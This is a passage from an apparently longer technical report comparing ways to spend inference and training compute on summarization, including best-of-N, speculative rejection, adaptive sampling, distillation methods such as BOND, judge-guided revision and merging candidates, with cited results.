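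This calculation assumes that the first training run succeeds and that nobody changes the goal afterward. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that when preferences change, best-of-N needs only a new reward model, whereas a trained summarizer must be retrained. A team that changes its instructions to labelers every month has to reach the break-even point within a month. Best-of-N also makes it easier to vary the compute by document, for example by sampling 64 candidates for an important document and one for a trivial post.

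### Dropping weak candidates early

Ordinary best-of-N finishes every candidate, including those that started badly. Speculative rejection, the method from Sun and colleagues, stops many of them partway:

1. Start far more responses than the GPU has room to finish.
2. When the memory is nearly full, score the unfinished responses with the reward model.
3. Drop a fixed share of them, such as the lowest-scoring half, and continue the rest.
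4. Repeat until the remaining responses are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

Dropping low-scoring responses early works because a response needs more memory as it grows, so a GPU that can finish 120 responses can start thousands. It also relies on early scores predicting final ones. In one example with 1,000 responses, a cutoff set just below the eventual winner's score at 256 tokens would have kept the winner and saved 85.5% of the tokens. That cutoff can't be known in advance, so the method drops a fixed share of responses instead.

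Sun and colleagues tested the method on general instructions. With the best combination of models, the method running on one GPU matched scores that best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to reach, in about the same time. The table shows win rates from GPT-4 Turbo's comparison of the method's selected responses with those from best-of-120.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
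|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 960 | 67.5% | 59.2% | 50.4% |
| Best of 3,840 | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
| Speculative rejection | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |

Speculative rejection fell well short of best-of-3,840 with Mistral-7B but was 14 points ahead with Llama-3-8B, which is surprising for a method designed to approximate best-of-N with less compute. The reward model's scores can't explain a gap that large unless GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model rated responses by different standards.

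The last column is more relevant to deciding how much compute to use. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been tuned to follow instructions, and generating 32 times as many candidates raised its win rate only from 50% to 53.4%. Speculative rejection also helped this model less than the others, which Sun and colleagues attribute to its shorter responses, because they left fewer chances to reject candidates early.

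TL;DR summaries are much shorter still, and 64 of them would not normally fill a GPU's memory. Suppose a developer instead scores all 64 candidates after 24 tokens and drops half. The base model then writes 2,304 tokens instead of 3,072, a saving of 25%, but the reward model has to score 64 half-finished summaries and then 32 complete ones. Without caching in the reward model, early rejection raises the total number of tokens the two models process from 32,144 to 44,176. With caching in both models, it lowers the total by 22%.

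Short summaries also give the reward model little text to score. In the roommate example, the accurate candidate B and the inaccurate candidate C both begin "Former roommate owes me 400 dollars for electricity and", so any score based on those nine words is the same for both. *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (2026), a paper on reasoning problems, notes that speculative rejection also has the drawback of never returning to a candidate it has dropped. A summary dropped for its clumsy opening is therefore lost, even if its ending would have been excellent.

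Reward models usually learn from complete texts. Sun and colleagues suggest training them to predict the final score from an unfinished one, which might make early rejection work better. Early rejection is probably most useful for long summaries of reports or meetings, where finishing one that starts badly wastes hundreds of tokens.

### Using fewer candidates when they are enough

Another way to save computation is to stop sampling once a good candidate appears. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and the program stops at the first candidate in the top 10%. It draws 10 candidates on average, and the candidate it keeps scores 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on average. Best-of-N with a fixed N needs 16 candidates to reach an average of 1.77. The saving comes from posts where a good candidate appears early, since best-of-N would keep sampling.

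Drawing candidates one at a time makes the reader wait, so a practical system would draw them in batches. With batches of eight, 57% of posts need only one batch. The average number of candidates rises to 14, but the program can choose the best of the last batch. This raises the average score of the chosen summary to 1.83 standard deviations, which would take about 19 candidates with a fixed N.

The program also needs an estimate of where the top 10% begins for each post. It can get one from the first few candidates, as in the rank-based stopping rule of *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, but the estimate is rough because the sample is small. In the normal model, an imperfect selector reduces the gain in true quality equally for both approaches, so the saving in candidates stays the same.

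Posts also differ in how much selection can help. If candidates vary in quality by a standard deviation of 1 point for half of all posts and only 0.1 for the other half, best-of-16 with a perfect selector gains 1.77 points on the first group and 0.18 on the second. Drawing just one candidate for each post in the second group nearly halves the total number of candidates and lowers the average gain by only 0.09 points. Moving the saved candidates to the first group would add about 0.14 points to the average, because going from 16 candidates to 31 helps much less than the first 16 did. Adapting N is therefore more useful for saving compute than for improving the best summaries.

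Researchers also study how to train a model to make this decision. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "learning to scale", a category that also includes learning when to reason longer or search for information. Sun and colleagues suggest a version for speculative rejection that would drop more candidates on prompts where early scores are more reliable, but they did not test it.

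### Training a model to write the winner

A developer can also spend the compute for selection during training, by teaching the model to write in one attempt the kind of summary that best-of-N would have returned. This is called distillation.

The simplest approach is to fine-tune the model on the winners, as ILF does with selected refinements. In tests on movie reviews, Amini and colleagues found that this could not reach high scores while staying close to the base model. One weakness is that the model learns nothing directly from the candidates that lost. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses both the highest- and the lowest-scoring of N outputs. Its method makes the winner more likely and sets a target for how much more likely it should become than the loser.

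BOND and variational best-of-N start from the mathematics of selection. Let u again be a summary's rank, from 0 to 1. Best-of-N changes how often a summary appears by a factor of $N u^{N-1}$. Sessa and colleagues show that this is exactly the model that maximizes

$$\text{average of } \ln u \;-\; \frac{1}{N-1} \times \text{KL divergence from the base model},$$

if every summary has its own rank and a negligible probability. Standard reinforcement learning has the same form, with the reward model's score in place of ln u. A developer can therefore imitate best-of-N by training on the logarithm of the rank. A larger N means a smaller penalty for moving away from the base model.

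The reward is the logarithm of a summary's rank, so a summary at rank 0.01 gets −4.6, one in the middle gets −0.7, and the best gets 0. Moving from rank 0.01 to the middle raises the reward over five times as much as moving from the middle to the top, so the training mainly teaches the model to avoid bad summaries. Because only ranks count, a few extremely high scores can't dominate the training. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make the method less vulnerable to reward hacking than ordinary reinforcement learning, although it still depends on the reward model's ranking.

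BOND also works in rounds. The best of two outputs, each of which is already the best of two, is the best of four. If a model learns to imitate its own best-of-2 perfectly in each round, six rounds equal best-of-64. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a single round makes a model only as good as best-of-N of the original. Ten rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,024, and the selector's errors can then spoil the result just as they do in ordinary best-of-N with a large N.

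Sessa and colleagues tested BOND on one-sentence summaries of news articles from XSum. Their reward model measured whether the article supported the summary, so the test gives little evidence of what readers prefer. The TL;DR experiment by Amini and colleagues is closer to this report's topic.

### The test on TL;DR

Amini and colleagues used a 2.8-billion-parameter base model and set N to 100. They fine-tuned it only on posts from two relationship forums, then tested it on new posts from those forums and from others. They estimated ranks by comparison with 200 summaries drawn from the base model. They used one reward model for training and selection, and a larger one to evaluate the results.

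Best-of-100 had the highest scores and win rates at every temperature. Variational best-of-N came closest, and it clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5. At higher temperatures, those two methods had similar win rates. BoNBoN and DPO, which trains directly on preferred and rejected summaries, were competitive only at the lower temperatures. The results were mostly similar on forums not seen in training.

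No people judged these summaries. The two reward models were versions of the same network, apparently trained on the same TL;DR comparisons, so they probably share some errors. One published example suggests why this matters. A woman writes that she loves staying at home with her boyfriend but feels guilty for turning him into "a 50 year-old when he's only 24". The larger reward model scored four summaries of her post, paraphrased in the table:

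| Method | Content of the summary | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | She is in a rut and asks for advice on changing things | 3.08 |
| PPO | She wants ideas for escaping a rut and living more fully | 4.59 |
| Variational best-of-N | The couple have lived together happily for over two years, but she is often bored after work and wants ideas | 6.79 |
| Best of 100 | The couple have been together for three years, both work full time, mostly stay in and have become boring, and she asks what they can do | 9.18 |

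None of the four summaries mentions her guilt, which is the reason she is asking. The variational model's summary says she feels bored, although she writes that she enjoys their lifestyle. The best-of-100 summary is 37 words long, about twice the length of any other, which may explain some of its higher score. One example can't show how common these problems are, but a 2.4-point gap between the last two summaries doesn't mean that readers would see an equally large difference.

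A model trained to imitate best-of-N takes far less compute to run than best-of-N sampling. Estimating the ranks for training took 2 million summaries if each of the 10,000 training episodes used a different post. Best-of-64 would need that many for about 31,000 posts. Training took about as long as PPO. In the experiment on movie reviews, Amini and colleagues found that 32 comparison samples per prompt worked almost as well as larger numbers, and generating them took 10 minutes on one GPU.

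Distillation and selection can also work together. If a model could perfectly imitate its own best-of-8, choosing among eight of its outputs would match best-of-64 of the original with about an eighth of the sampling compute. Real imitation is imperfect, and a distilled model may write such similar summaries that choosing among them helps little. One remedy is to train the model for use with best-of-N. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* explains that such a model can vary its outputs more because only one of the N needs to be good. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to mathematics problems.

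Theory doesn't settle whether a developer should train the model or select from its outputs. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Seamus, Raman and colleagues) compares the two on a simplified task of generating strings of zeros and ones. Fine-tuning on good examples works better if the model can represent the right answer, and its advantage depends on the output's length. If the model can't, the result depends on how it falls short.

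### Would revising a draft be a better use?

A revision takes more compute than another candidate. Suppose a model reads a draft and writes a 50-token comment, and another model then rewrites the draft. If both have cached the post, they read and write about 244 tokens in total, compared with 96 for generating and scoring one more candidate. With the compute for one revision, best-of-N could draw two or three extra candidates.

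Revision is also slow, because each step has to wait for the one before it. Writing a draft and revising it nine times requires generating 930 tokens in sequence, while best-of-N can generate any number of candidates in parallel in the time it takes to write 48 tokens.

Zhou and colleagues' JETTS benchmark tests judges in both roles. In the selection test, a model writes ten responses, nine sampled randomly and one generated at temperature zero, and the judge picks one. In the revision test, the model starts with the temperature-zero response and revises it up to nine times using the judge's comments, and the judge then picks from all the versions. Both tests allow the same number of responses, but they don't use equal computation because revision involves extra reading and comments, although it often ended early.

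Of the eight datasets, three contain mathematics problems, three contain programming tasks, and two test how well a model follows instructions. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check. AlpacaEval, the closest of the eight to summarization, uses open-ended requests and has GPT-4 Turbo evaluate the responses.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement over the temperature-zero response each selection method achieved. Averaged across datasets, the best judge achieved 18%, the best reward model 11%, and random choice −19%. Random choice scored below zero because a typical sample was worse than the temperature-zero response. Judges helped most on instruction following, where they improved results on AlpacaEval but not on IFEval, while most judges made results worse on code.

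On average, revision did worse than the better of two alternatives: selecting from ten responses or returning the temperature-zero response. For each of the six judges that could write comments, the researchers divided the result of revision by that of the better alternative, so a value above 1 would mean revision was worthwhile. The averages ranged from 0.94 to 0.996, and the largest losses, up to 10%, were on instruction following.

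The judges' comments were the main problem. Judges often praised incorrect responses for being easy to read, or criticized the style of correct ones until the model changed a right answer to a wrong one. Many revisions hardly differed from the first response. Even a perfect selector would have done worse with the revisions than with ten independent responses, because the revisions were less varied. Even for Llama-3.1-8B, the model that revised most, judges most often chose the original draft as the final response.

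*HelpSteer3*, described in the previous section, found the opposite on difficult chat requests, where revising and then selecting beat best-of-16 with about the same number of tokens. Its models had learned from people how to comment and revise. JETTS used judges trained mainly to evaluate, and gave their comments to models that had not been trained to revise. The quality of the comments could explain the different results. However, *HelpSteer3* also revised several different responses, while JETTS revised only one.

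These results favor using the first part of a compute budget to generate several independent summaries. Revising makes more sense when the comments contain information the base model lacks, such as a person's correction or the result of a reliable factual check. The judges in JETTS had at most 70 billion parameters, and current models probably write more useful comments.

### Merging several candidates

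Selection discards the losing candidates, even when they contain something the winner lacks. In the roommate example, candidate B describes the payment delay accurately, while candidate C mentions the shared friends. A model that reads both could write: "Former roommate owes me 400 dollars for electricity and keeps putting it off. We share friends, so I don't want to go to court. How do I ask again without a fight?" This is better than any of the four candidates, and the base model might rarely write it on its own.

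Merging the sampled summaries into one doesn't have to take more compute than selecting the best. A model that reads the post once, followed by 64 summaries, reads 3,472 tokens and writes 48 more. Without caching, a reward model reads about eight times as many tokens, because it rereads the post with each summary. Merging does make the reader wait for one more summary to be generated, and the model has to handle a longer input.

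*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) tests a form of merging on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. A model writes 16 solutions in parallel, condenses them into a short text, and uses that text to write eight more. It then condenses those eight and writes four. The paper compares summarizing all the solutions together with passing on two of them unchanged. A single summary, or two top solutions chosen separately for each new attempt, tended to work best, especially with larger budgets. The paper suggests that o3-mini could find useful clues even in incorrect solutions.

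An incorrect summary can contain useful details too, but a model that merges candidates may also copy its errors. If most candidates include the false claim that the roommate refuses to pay, the merged summary probably will as well. Wrong steps in mathematics often lead to contradictions that the model can detect, but a false detail in a summary can be consistent with everything else, so the model needs to check each detail against the post. A developer can also add the merged summary to the original candidates and let the selector choose. This requires scoring one more summary and allows the system to fall back on an unmerged one.
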